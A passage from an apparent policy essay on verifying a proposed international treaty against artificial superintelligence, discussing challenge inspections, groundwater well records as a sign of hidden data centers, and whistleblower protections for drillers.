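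*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with stricter conditions for inspections. It would require consensus in an Executive Council before a challenge inspection and allow at most 20 a year per party. The United States and China would be the council's first members. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, unless the country under suspicion had no vote.

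Groundwater also takes time to investigate. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. In that time, inspectors could read the flow meters and lower a thermometer into existing wells, but they probably could not drill a new borehole and wait for its temperature to settle. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, is a better model because it would give inspectors up to 60 days, with a possible extension, and let them drill for radioactive samples if its council approved.

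If a state blocked inspections and falsified its records, outsiders would depend more on intelligence agencies and informants. Baker and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting, rewards and regular meetings between employees and verifiers. They expect an underground data center to involve more accomplices than an ordinary one, and a well field would add drilling crews, pump suppliers and pipe layers. The state could use military engineers instead, or tell the drillers that the wells were for a factory.

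A driller in that position could report only a location, a depth and a flow rate. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues protects people who reveal undeclared data centers, but it might not cover a driller who did not know there was one. Negotiators could fix this by also protecting people who report large unregistered well fields.

Well records would be little help in finding the smallest violations. Scher and colleagues propose banning any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. At 1 to 2 kW per chip, 16 chips give off 16 to 32 kW of heat, which less than 1 litre of groundwater per second could carry away. Thousands of ordinary heat pumps use similar flows, so a well cooling such a cluster would be hard to pick out.
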